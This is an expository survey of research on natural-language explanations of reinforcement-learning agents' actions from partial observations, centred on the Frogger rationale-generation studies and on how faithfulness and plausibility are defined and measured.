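# Natural-Language Explanations of Agent Actions from Local Observations

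## What it means to explain an action from a local view

A natural-language explanation of an agent's action is a sentence or two giving a reason for something the agent did. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. It might control a video game character, a rescue robot or a car. Many agents choose actions with a neural network, whose intermediate numbers mean little even to the engineers who trained it. People who work beside such a system, or who have to decide whether to trust it, usually want a short explanation of why it acted as it did. Researchers have built systems that give these explanations in plain English for the arcade game Frogger, text adventures, simulated search and rescue, StarCraft battles, teams of robots, driving, and language models that play games such as poker.

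Agents often see only part of their world. A game character may perceive only the squares around it, and a car's cameras cannot see behind a parked truck. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, produced an explanation for a frog hopping forward in Frogger that begins "The path in front of me was clear". It is short, and anyone looking at the screen can check it. Such an explanation works well when the reason for the action was in view. It is much less useful when the agent acted on something it saw a minute earlier, or to reach a goal a hundred steps away.

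### An agent with a partial view

The usual mathematical model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a global state $s_t$, its full condition, including whatever the agent cannot perceive. The agent receives a local observation $o_t$, the part of the world it can perceive, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward, a number it is trained to maximize over the long run. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains agents that see a 5×5 window of a 9×9 board.

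A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action. It would be convenient if the policy needed only $o_t$. But one observation does not fully identify the state, as Nasir and colleagues point out, so the best action depends on the whole history. The policy is therefore

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

the probability of each action given everything the agent has observed so far. (A full history also lists the agent's own past actions. One can fold those into the observations.)

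Some of what an agent has to remember makes no difference to what it is doing now. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. It waits the same way whatever it saw, so someone who watches it halfway through the wait sees no sign of either fact. Yet the robot must remember both facts throughout the wait, which takes two bits of memory if each has two possible values. It needs one bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

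### What the explainer sees

The explainer is the system that writes the explanation. It may be the agent itself or a separate model, and either way one can treat it as a function

$$e_t = g(x_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $e_t$ is the sentence, and $x_t$ is whatever the explainer receives about the world. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, set up the problem in much the same way: their explainer maps a sequence of states, covering every vehicle on a stretch of road, to an English sentence.

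What an explainer can say depends heavily on whether $x_t$ is the current observation $o_t$, the whole history $o_1, \dots, o_t$, or the global state $s_t$. The game of Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, illustrates the difference. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the game. In the first, the player learns only whether the last shot hit. The second shows every past hit and miss, and the third also reveals the ships. Suppose a player fires at C3 and somebody asks why. Given only the last result, an explainer could answer (in these invented examples) "The last shot hit." Given the history, it could answer "C1 and C2 were both hits, so the ship probably lies along row C." Given the ships' positions, it could answer "There was a ship at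 C3", which is true but is something the player could not have known.

So there is a cost to showing the explainer more than the agent saw. The policy's only input is the history. Once the history is fixed, nothing else in $s_t$ can change the action:

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

An explainer that sees the full board can cite true facts that bear on whether the move was good but played no part in producing it. Training complicates this a little, because a policy may have learned habits that suit the hidden layout. A hidden fact then helps explain why the habit exists, though it still did not trigger this particular move.

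Ehsan and colleagues asked whether the explainer should use the same information as the agent, or whether more information is worth having even if it makes the explainer's task harder. They tried both, giving the explainer a 7×7 window around the frog in one version and the whole board in the other. Other systems vary what the explainer knows about the agent itself. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hide the agent's decision, $a_t$, from the explainer so that it has to reason from the events that led up to the decision rather than restate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2016 system by N. Wang and colleagues that filled sentence templates with quantities from the decision process, such as the probability of each outcome and the reward the agent expected.

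### An invented example: the sign and the fork

The following example is invented but closely resembles the T-maze, an established test of agent memory. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of these mazes, where a "turn left" or "turn right" cue appears only at the start of each corridor.

An agent starts beside a sign that points left on half of all runs and right on the other half. The agent reads the sign, walks ten steps, and reaches a fork where it can no longer see the sign. Both branches are clear. The agent always turns the way the sign pointed, and on this run it turns left.

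When an explainer receives only $o_t$ and $a_t$, its input shows two open branches and a left turn. It can truthfully write "Left was clear," but right was also clear, so "Right was clear" would have explained a right turn equally well. An explainer that receives the history can write "The sign pointed left" because the sign appeared in an earlier observation.

Suppose each sentence goes to a reader, who then predicts the agent's turn on later runs while able to see the sign, the corridor and the fork. "Left was clear" doesn't help the reader predict the turn, because both branches are always clear. Tossing a coin is right 50% of the time, and so is taking the sentence literally and always predicting left, since the sign points left on half the runs. A reader who knows about the sign predicts the turn correctly 100% of the time.

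A cleverer explainer could do better from the same view only by guessing. Suppose that in another run the sign is blank, and the agent turns left because it had earlier tried the right branch and found a dead end further along. At the fork, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the same as before, so $g$ must return the same sentence for both runs (or the same distribution over sentences, if its output is random), even though "The sign pointed left" is true only of the first.

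An explainer can often guess correctly by using a rule from training that connects turns to signs, even though the view at the fork does not contain that rule. If nine in ten of the left turns in its training data followed a sign, an explainer that always credits the sign will be right nine times in ten, and on the tenth it will describe an arrow on a blank board. When the agent always obeys a sign, a left turn does imply a left-pointing sign, so the explainer can seem to have recovered the agent's memory when it has only applied the rule.

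In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) picked moments when a simulated rescue robot's move fitted two strategies, clearing rubble as soon as possible or exploring every room first. They then asked the language model GPT-4 to explain the move without telling it how the robot usually behaved. GPT-4 tended to assume that the robot was following the rubble-clearing strategy. It identified the strategy correctly in 14 of 20 cases when the robot was following that one, and in none of 20 when the robot was exploring first.

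At the fork, the missing fact lies in the past, but it can also lie in the future. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) notes that the player in the text adventure *Zork* has to pick up a lamp early on, for no reward, and needs it only much later to get through a place without light. Even the full history may not be enough to explain picking up the lamp, because the agent has not reached the dark place yet. The number of steps, ahead or back, that an action or its explanation takes into account is called its horizon. The horizon is long for picking up the lamp, because the lamp is needed many steps later.

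### Grounded, faithful and plausible

Suppose an agent reaches a fork, sees no danger down either branch, and goes left because a sign points that way. An explanation of this action is grounded if its factual statements are true of what the agent observed, as "Left was clear" is. It is faithful if it names what actually led the agent to its action, as "The sign pointed left" does. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "The right branch looked dangerous, so I kept left" is plausible to someone who never saw the fork, but it is neither grounded nor faithful.

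Much of the literature uses "rationale" to mean a short natural-language reason for an action, which may or may not reflect how the agent chose it. Ehsan and colleagues state that their rationales justify an action as a human player might, and do not necessarily reveal the agent's decision process.

The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one matters most when somebody relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. Giving the judge that reason may be worse than giving none. They also observe that a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to be plausible, but that this training does not guarantee faithfulness. They argue that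 asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the fork example illustrates why. If a rock had blocked the left branch, the agent might have ignored the sign and gone right. If so, "left was clear" identifies a real condition of the turn and deserves some credit, but it omits the sign, which made the agent choose left over right.

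### How researchers score explanations

Preference ratings record which explanations people like, so they measure plausibility. Ehsan and colleagues had participants rate rationales on five-point scales, for example on whether a rationale adequately justified the action. In a second study, participants chose between two explainers.

Next-action prediction asks whether a reader who has the explanation can foresee what the agent does next. A close relative, which researchers call simulatability, asks the reader to predict the system's output on new inputs. In both cases the score needs a baseline from readers who have no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take the improvement over that baseline and divide it by the largest improvement possible:

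$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

With a baseline of 50% at the fork, "left was clear" scores $(0.5 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0$ and "the sign pointed left" scores $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$. A negative score means the explanation misleads. When Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models explaining their own answers, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

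The baseline is easy to get wrong, particularly when the reader is a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave such readers only a description of a text-classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, the readers matched the classifier's outputs more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations. Similarly, a reader at the fork who assumes that agents obey signs could score 100% without an explanation, so adding one could not improve the score.

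A hallucination count is the number of statements in an explanation that are false of the situation or have no basis in it. The count depends on what the checker compares the statements with. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests for hallucination in the actions of language-model agents, distinguishes conflicts with the task instructions, with the history and with the current observation. The same division is useful for explanations. A checker who has only the view at the fork will wrongly mark "The sign pointed left" as a hallucination, but will accept "left was clear".

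Intervention tests change the stated reason or the input and check whether the action changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, do both with driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In one test they rewrite the reasoning and keep the camera images the same, and in the other they erase an object that the reasoning names from the images and run the model again. Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtract the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Rewriting the reason can test it only if the agent produces it before acting. If a separate explainer writes the reason afterwards, the test has to change the input.

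Interventions can reveal errors that can't be found by checking predictions alone. Suppose a lamp at the start of the invented corridor glows green whenever the sign points left. The explanation "It turns left when the lamp is green" would predict every turn, but switching the lamp without changing the sign would not affect which way the agent turns.

Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two interventions on the same puzzles, in which a small language model looks up a chain of facts and writes down each step. Editing a written step switched the final answer to the one the edit implied in 88% of cases.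 When they left the text alone and altered the network's internal activity at that step, the figure was 77%. They recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

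## Frogger: training a network to explain moves from a small window or the whole board

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen to the top one hop at a time, dodging traffic in the lower half and then crossing a river by jumping between floating logs. Between 2017 and 2019, Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison, Mark Riedl and colleagues built several systems that explain each hop in a sentence or two of English. Other researchers had already turned simulation logs and computer-made plans into explanations. But Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Rationalization*, believed they were the first to apply language-translation networks to the internal data of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial, error and reward.

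### Explaining a hop as a person would

Harrison and colleagues define rationalization as explaining an agent's behavior as if a human had done it, and contrast it with a literal account of the decision. Many game-playing agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the long-run reward the agent can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Literally, such an agent hops because hopping had the highest Q value. That explanation is faithful but uninformative to most people. Describing how the agent arrived at the value makes the explanation harder to follow for someone without training in computer science.

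A rationalization trades accuracy about how the agent chose its action for a sentence that anyone can follow, produced quickly enough to be useful while the agent is still acting. Harrison and colleagues justify this trade by observing that people do not generally know how their own brains reach a decision, so they probably invent plausible reasons on the spot, and listeners still learn something from those reasons.

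The analogy is limited because someone who hears a player's invented reason has at least faced similar choices with a similar brain. A Q-learning agent might hop for a reason that would never occur to a player, and the system would still produce the kind of reason a player would give. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that rationalizations could be harmful to someone trying to understand why an algorithm acts as it does. They suggest adding slower, more exact explanations where accuracy matters.

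Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* quotes a sentence from the first system: "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath." The program was in a situation like one that a player had described in similar words, but it was not itself looking forward to anything or out of breath. According to Quartz, Riedl said the system predicts how a human would describe the situation.

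By 2019 the researchers had changed the name to "rationale generation". Ehsan and colleagues explain that "rationalization" can suggest making excuses for an action, often a controversial one. They also wanted a term that places agency with the person who receives and interprets the explanation, not with the program.

### A grammar built from 225 remarks

The first system needed examples of game situations paired with reasons in English. Harrison and colleagues recruited 12 players online, four from Asia, three from Europe and five from North America. Each played the same level while thinking aloud, as if speaking to another person. A transcription service turned the recordings into text. The players then picked out the remarks they thought important from their own transcripts and matched them to particular actions, which produced 225 action-explanation pairs.

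Free-form remarks are hard to score because a generated sentence can be right without matching anything in the test data. So the researchers sorted the remarks into groups by hand and wrote a grammar, a set of rules for producing many sentences like them. Each rule applies to certain triples $(s_1, a, s_2)$, where $s_1$ is the state before the move, $a$ is the action and $s_2$ is the resulting state. A state consists of the frog's coordinates and the full map. For example, a hypothetical rule might cover every triple in which the frog hops up and lands on a log, and produce variations on "I jumped up to catch the log."

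Harrison and colleagues ran the grammar over every possible triple on a map. They set aside 20% of the triples under each rule for testing, and copied the rest until each rule had 1,000 training examples. Then they blanked out a random 30% of the map's rows in both states to discourage the network from memorizing particular maps.

The network that learned from these examples was an encoder-decoder, a design that engineers mostly used for translating between human languages. The encoder reads the input symbols $x_1, \dots, x_n$ one at a time. At each symbol it updates a list of numbers, $h_i$, that represents what it has read so far. The decoder then writes the sentence one word at a time. For the $j$th word, an attention mechanism gives each input position $i$ a weight $\alpha_{ji}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the decoder the weighted sum

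$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ji} h_i.$$

Without attention, the decoder would have to work from one fixed-length summary of a long input and might lose details. Training adjusts the network to make the example sentences more probable, where the probability of a sentence $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

Neither formula includes the agent's policy. The attention weights indicate which parts of the input the network used to word its explanation, and these may differ from the parts that led the agent to move.

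### What the accuracy figures measure

Harrison and colleagues scored each output sentence by finding the most similar sentence the grammar could produce and checking whether that sentence came from the same rule as the test example. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that translation researchers use to compare the short word sequences in two sentences. If no sentence from the grammar scored above 0.7, they counted the output as wrong.

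That cutoff allows some bad errors. BLEU usually compares sequences of one to four words, so a 12-word sentence still scores about 0.9 when only its last word is wrong, even if that word is "behind" instead of "ahead".

The researchers trained a separate network on each of three random maps. Cars filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the lower part, and logs filled the same share of the upper part. The table below shows how often each network's sentences matched the right rule, on its own map and on the other two. (The headings of the original table appear to swap training and testing for the cross-map results, so the layout here follows the paper's text.)

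| Trained on | Tested on 25% map | Tested on 50% map | Tested on 75% map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% map | 0.777 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| 50% map | 0.453 | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| 75% map | 0.442 | 0.732 | 0.80 |
| Baseline: always the most common rule | 0.168 | 0.204 | 0.178 |

Each network did far better than the baseline on the map it was trained on. Choosing sentences at random scored 0.00 on every map. The network trained on the sparsest map did poorly on the others, scoring 0.124 and 0.159, which is worse than always using the most common rule. Harrison and colleagues think the sparsest map had too few obstacles to learn from. The network trained on the densest map scored 0.732 on the 50% map, slightly better than the network trained there. The researchers suggest that the two maps happened to have similar densities.

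So the network could learn when the grammar gives each kind of reason, at least on maps like the one it trained on. The figures are not evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the test involves no agent. The test triples come from all possible moves on the map, including hops a competent agent would never make, so the score would be the same whatever policy was playing. The input also contains $s_2$, the outcome of the move, which an agent can at best predict when it chooses.

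In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, the same three researchers trained a network to do the reverse and reconstruct the state and action that a sentence described (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017). They then used the network to advise new agents on unfamiliar maps. They limited the state to the 3×3 grid around the frog so that the network would not link words to unrelated parts of the board. Agents with this advice learned faster than plain Q-learning agents on all three test maps.

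This suggests that sentences about a very small view can contain usable information about what to do next. That is hard to reconcile with the results on two of the maps, where the advice worked better when 40% of the training sentences came from a randomly chosen rule than when 20% did. The researchers added these errors deliberately, and they suspect that the extra noise kept the network from fitting its training data too closely.

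The example moves in that study were also easy to describe locally, since the frog only had to move forward one row. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that people usually explain an action as part of a longer sequence of goal-directed behavior, which a sentence attached to a single action does not capture.

### Recording 60 players

Writing the grammar took a lot of work. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar in their 2018 paper, *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, and trained on players' own words. The 2019 paper describes the same collection method in more detail.

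After each move, the game paused for 10 seconds and turned on the player's microphone. The player explained the move aloud, then could correct the software's transcript. In a trial with 14 people, players often repeated a move for the same reason, so the researchers added a button that reused the previous explanation. At the end, each player stepped through a replay and could edit any explanation again. Sixty players recruited online each spent about 36 minutes on the task. Together they supplied more than 2,000 pairs of a move and a reason, which the researchers used for training without cleaning them.

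Pausing after every move makes it easy to match each sentence to the right board, but it probably also encourages short-term reasons. Suppose a player decides to go right and then up twice to reach a gap in the traffic. The player has to explain that one decision three times, and by the third the gap may no longer seem worth mentioning. Players also spoke after moving, so some of the reasons in the corpus may have occurred to them only afterwards. The training sentences may therefore not be faithful even to the players' own decisions, though this is no problem for a system meant to sound like a player.

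Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) later reused the corpus, which they counted as 1,935 unique examples, in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*. They trained one network to write advice from an image of the game, and another to score each action from the image and the advice. A Frogger agent that followed these scores early in training soon learned a decent policy, while an agent without them struggled for the first 3,000 games. It's unclear how much the language contributed, because the scoring network also saw the image and the corpus contains the players' moves as well as their reasons. The agent may have gained just from copying good players.

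A corpus like this covers only one game. Riedl told Quartz that the first system would need new training to explain any other task, and the same is true of its successors. Later explainers built on large language models, including one for search and rescue, don't need such a corpus.

### Turning the board into symbols

The 2018 and 2019 explainers read the board as a sequence of symbols, one per square, each standing for the kind of object there. The researchers then append the frog's position, the action it has just taken and the number of lives left. As an invented miniature, take a row of three squares with a car, a gap and the frog. If the frog is at column 3 of row 1, has just chosen to hop up and has two lives left, the input might be

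`car empty frog 3 1 up 2`

The real input was much longer, at 261 tokens in the 2018 version by Ehsan and colleagues, with 491 possible input symbols and an output vocabulary of 1,104 words. If those 261 tokens include the whole board, nearly all of them are squares, and a 7×7 window of 49 squares covers a little under a fifth of the board.

The input no longer includes the outcome of the move, $s_2$. It also contains no earlier boards, so if the frog has waited two turns for a log, the explainer can only guess that it waited. A single snapshot does not directly show which way a car is moving, although the network could learn this if the cars in a given lane always go the same way.

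The network is again an encoder-decoder with attention. Because they had little training data, Ehsan and colleagues built it from gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the memory cells in the 2017 network. Each GRU used a list of 256 numbers, and they trained the network for 100 passes through the data.

### The 7×7 window and the whole board

The focused-view explainer receives only the 7×7 window, which extends three squares from the frog in each direction. The agent that plays the game uses the same window. It is a tabular Q-learning agent, which stores a Q value for every view and action it has met. Such an agent learns only when views recur, and small views recur far more often than whole boards. Ehsan and colleagues gave the explainer this window because the agent played well with it. They think that playing Frogger optimally and explaining a move usually require no more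 context than that.

Li, Hao and Fulop (2025), in *Frog Soup*, describe the Atari version of the game as more demanding, because landing a frog in a free bay beyond the river takes several steps of planning against a time limit. Yet when they had o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, play it with no Frogger training, the model scored highest in a setup that gave it no past steps. Adding past steps often lowered the score, apparently because the model then favored moves it had made frequently. This is evidence that Frogger needs little history, but not that a small window is enough, because the model received the positions of objects all over the screen.

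An agent with a small window is not necessarily short-sighted. In the version of Frogger that Harrison and colleagues used for their advice experiments, reaching the goal earns 100 points and each ordinary hop costs 1. Suppose the goal is eight hops away, well outside the window, and the agent values reward 10% less for each step it has to wait (an invented rate). If nothing goes wrong, the value of the first hop is

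$$100 \times 0.9^7 - (1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^6) \approx 47.8 - 5.2 = 42.6.$$

All of the positive value comes from a goal the agent cannot see. The agent doesn't need to see it, because its table summarizes how earlier games went after similar views. When the focused-view explainer writes that the path ahead was clear, it cites something that was in the agent's input but doesn't explain why going up was valuable.

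The complete-view explainer receives the entire board. Ehsan and colleagues added noise to this input, replacing each square with a dummy value 20% of the time, to keep the network from learning coincidental patterns in a small corpus and to give every part of the screen an equal chance to influence the sentence. They expected this version's explanations to reflect longer-term planning.

In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) wrote of the two designs that the focused view accurately reflects what the agent is considering, while the complete view can include information it is not. (They also say the first system had a 7×7 window, but the 2017 paper describes its input as the full map.) Sharing the agent's window does not guarantee faithful explanations, though, because the explainer does not take the Q table as input. Two agents with different Q tables would get the same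 explanation if they made the same move from the same position with the same number of lives.

The window doesn't fully prevent references to distant objects, either. Both explainers were trained on explanations from players who could see the whole screen. When a player's explanation mentioned a log five rows away, the focused-view explainer was trained on that explanation paired with a window that didn't contain the log. Such pairs can teach it to mention a distant log whether or not there is one.

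### Two explanations of the same move

Ehsan and colleagues print outputs from both explainers for the same four moves. For a hop to the right, the focused-view explainer generated "I had cars to the left and in front of me", with avoiding them as the reason. The complete-view explainer generated "I moved right to be more centered", with the further reason that this left more time to react to a car from either side. Readers can check the claim about the cars by looking at the squares next to the frog. Being more centered would apply as a reason almost anywhere on the road, with or without a car nearby, so it is harder to disprove but explains less about why the frog moved at that moment.

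For a hop to the left, the focused-view output was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." This explanation refers to the next move, which a 7×7 window allows if the log is within three squares. The complete-view output was longer and garbled. Its reason for the move was that "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time", followed by a plan to jump off if "the law" went to the right of the screen. "Law" is presumably a speech recognition error for "log" that the network learned.

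In the third example, the frog hops backwards. The focused-view explainer produced "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." The complete-view explainer produced the explanation that "the middle log was not going to come in time" and that the logs had to line up before the frog jumped across all three.

In the last two examples, the complete-view explainer describes a longer-term plan. If a tabular Q-learning agent had made these moves, the plan would be fictional. Such an agent looks up the best action for its current view and does so again after each move, so it never decides in advance to jump off a log if it drifts too far. The focused-view sentence about jumping onto the next log has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it also attributes an intention to the frog.

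In their user studies, however, Ehsan and colleagues used moves from human players rather than a Q-learning agent. The players could see the whole screen and may well have had plans. For those moves, the complete-view explainer's input was closer to what the player saw. Most participants preferred its explanations.

The complete-view explainer differs from the focused-view one in both view and noise, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to its longer and more forward-looking sentences. Noise alone might favor general reasons, such as being more centered, over reasons that mention the car in front, because that car would sometimes be missing from the network's input. With a fifth of the squares replaced, about ten of the 49 squares nearest the frog would be missing on average. Separating the effects would require two more explainers, one with the 7×7 window and noise and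 one with the whole board and no noise, but the 2019 paper reports neither.

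## Frogger: which explanations people preferred, and what that shows

Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers who built the Frogger explainers ran three studies of what people thought of the output. Participants preferred a robot that gave reasons to one that only announced its moves, and they later preferred complete-view explanations to focused-view ones by roughly three to one. The researchers did not check in any of these studies whether an explanation matched the actual reason for the move.

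### Three robots fetching food

For the 2017 study, Harrison and colleagues recruited 53 adults online and asked them to imagine being stuck inside a protective dome, where their survival depended on robots fetching food from outside. The robots had to cross a field of boulders in a version of Frogger with new graphics.

All three robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. The rationalizing robot displayed sentences from the translation network, such as one about waiting patiently for a break in the boulders. The action-declaring robot announced each move ("I will move right") without giving a reason. The numerical robot displayed utility values, which estimate how good each action is. Participants watched six videos, three of successes and three of failures, and ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were.

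The rationalizing robot got the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places, and the numerical robot the most third places. The rationalizing robot ranked significantly higher than the action-declaring one (p = 0.0059), and both ranked significantly higher than the numerical robot (p < 0.001).

Participants most often said they liked the rationalizing robot because it explained why it acted. Some also liked its personality, including one who thought of it as a friend and another who looked forward to its next remark. A few preferred the action-declaring robot because it was simple, and one of them complained that the rationalizing robot "talks too much".

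These rankings don't show how much people valued the reasons and how much they simply liked a chatty robot. Including a robot that was equally chatty but gave wrong reasons would have helped to distinguish the two. Harrison and colleagues suggested a similar test for future work, adding more and more errors to the rationales to find out when people lose confidence.

### Rating the explanations of five moves

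In the first of their two 2019 studies, Ehsan and colleagues included wrong reasons of a sort. They showed 128 people five videos, each of a single Frogger move, with three rationales for each move:

- a sentence generated by one of the explainers
- a sentence picked at random from the players' recorded explanations
- an "exemplary" sentence from the same recordings, which three researchers had unanimously chosen as the best for that move.

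Half of the participants saw focused-view sentences and the other half saw complete-view sentences. They rated how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each rationale made them confident in the character's ability to do its task, looked like a human had made it, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. That came to 60 ratings per person. (The researchers stopped at five moves because people in a pretest got tired after that.)

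People rated both explainers' sentences above the random ones on all four questions, and the exemplary sentences above both explainers'. The random sentences came from real players, so the explainers can't have scored higher just by sounding human, and their sentences must have fitted the situation better. That is fairly easy to do, though, since a random sentence might be about logs while the frog is on the road.

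Participants noticed some false statements. One had very little confidence in the random and focused-view rationales because they mentioned an object that wasn't there or got the order of events wrong. So the ratings partly reflect whether a rationale accurately describes the screen. Participants had no way to see how the agent chose its move, so their ratings can't reflect that. One participant judged understandability by whether the reasons were ones they would have given themselves.

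Participants rated the complete-view sentences closer to the exemplary ones than the focused-view sentences (p = 0.005), partly because they rated the exemplary sentences lower when these appeared next to complete-view ones. Ehsan and colleagues think people were rating the three sentences relative to each other, which makes it hard to compare scores between the two groups. Each group also saw only five generated sentences, so a couple of unusually good or bad ones could have made a large difference.

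### Comparing the two explainers directly

In the second 2019 study, 65 new participants saw focused-view and complete-view rationales for the same moves, labeled only as System A and System B. They said which system made them more confident in the agent. Then they imagined owning a companion robot and said which style of explanation they would want after it made a mistake, and after it did something unexpected but not wrong.

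| Question | Preferred focused-view | Preferred complete-view | Share preferring complete-view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 | 76% |
| Explaining a mistake | 17 | 46 | 73% |
| Explaining unexpected behavior | 18 | 45 | 71% |

(Each row adds up to 63 rather than 65.) All three preferences were statistically significant.

People who preferred the complete-view rationales mostly mentioned foresight and awareness of the surroundings. One said that knowing the agent's plans would let them catch its mistakes before they happened. Another wanted to know the steps that led to a mistake so they could fix the reasoning. A participant who found the focused-view rationales vague said they were about "the raw mechanics of the very next move". The complete-view rationales contained more garbled language, but one participant said the details made up for that.

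Others found the focused-view rationales easier to read, and one liked that anyone could understand them, whatever their education. Some thought looking at one step at a time would make it easier to find out what had gone wrong. Participants were happy with a short rationale when the move was trivial.

It's not clear how much of the preference was for a wider view and how much was for longer sentences. In the four pairs of examples Ehsan and colleagues print, the complete-view rationales average 28 words and the focused-view ones 16. Nearly all the difference comes from the two moves on the river. On the road, the lengths are almost the same (22 words each for one move, 18 and 17 for the other). A focused-view explainer that wrote longer sentences would have been a useful comparison.

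Ehsan and colleagues propose agents that can switch between the two styles, using the focused-view explainer when a short, simple explanation is needed and the complete-view explainer, or a hybrid, when the agent fails or does something unexpected. This fits the preferences in the table. But participants answered the questions about mistakes and surprises for an imaginary robot, so none of them had to find a real fault using either kind of rationale.

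### Preference and faithfulness

Human players made the moves in both 2019 studies. Georgia Tech's announcement of the results described spectators watching the AI agent play, which could easily suggest that the rationales explained an AI's decisions. Because there was no agent whose reasons the rationales could match, the studies measured plausibility and could not have measured faithfulness.

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who was not involved in the research, told Communications of the ACM that the preference for the complete view was interesting because it suggests what context a rationale should use.

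Preferences are a good guide for some purposes. Ehsan and colleagues give the example of a companion agent that has to be relatable to keep its user engaged. If people enjoy the agent's remarks, the remarks serve that purpose, even if they don't describe how the agent chose its actions.

But many participants wanted the complete-view rationales for purposes that require faithfulness. Hearing a plan helps someone catch a mistake early only if the agent is going to follow that plan, and correcting a robot's stated reasoning helps fix the robot only if it actually reasoned that way. So the participants' reasons support faithful explanations with foresight, but the studies don't establish that the complete-view explainer provides them.

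### A truck outside the window

The problem is clearest when a complete-view explainer describes an agent that sees only the 7×7 window. In an invented example, a truck is four squares to the right of the frog, just outside the window, and heading towards it. The agent hops left, and the explainer writes "I moved left because a truck was coming from the right," even though the agent could not see the truck.

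A viewer checks the screen, sees the truck and concludes that the explanation is accurate. The statement about the truck is true, but it isn't grounded, because the agent never observed the truck. It isn't faithful either, because erasing the truck wouldn't change the agent's input or its choice of move. The viewer can't discover this by watching, because the viewer sees the whole board.

Suppose a fast truck enters the window a few moves later and hits the frog. Someone who believed the explanation would assume the agent tracks distant trucks and misjudged this one's speed. They might retrain it on faster traffic when it needed a larger window.

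This is a serious objection to using complete-view rationales for failures, at least when the agent's view is narrow, because people would get the less faithful account when they are trying to find a fault. It doesn't apply to an agent that sees the whole board, since the explainer and the agent then have the same information. Even for a narrow-view agent, the wider view could be useful if the explainer marked which facts the agent couldn't see. After a collision, "A truck was coming from the right, outside the agent's view" would be much more helpful.

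### Does a learned value contain a plan?

One reply is that an agent with a narrow view can still act to gain distant rewards, like the frog in the earlier worked example, whose hop was worth 42.6. Ehsan and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation must explain such a number by describing how the current action affects later ones. On this view, a forward-looking rationale describes in words what the number already includes.

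This is half right, but you can't tell from the number which future it came from. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this with a small example. An agent can go up or down, and after either move it can choose a reward of 2 or 1. The best total is 2 either way, so someone told only that the starting position is worth 2 can't work out which route the agent expects to take. Likewise, a Frogger position could be worth 42.6 because of a route across the left-hand logs or an equally good route across the right-hand ones.

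Running the trained agent forward in a simulator and describing what it does often works well as a forecast, but it can miss the reason for the agent's choice. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. The agent came to overestimate the chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped early. A simulation of the real game gives the correct chance, so it would not reveal the overestimate that made the agent stop early.

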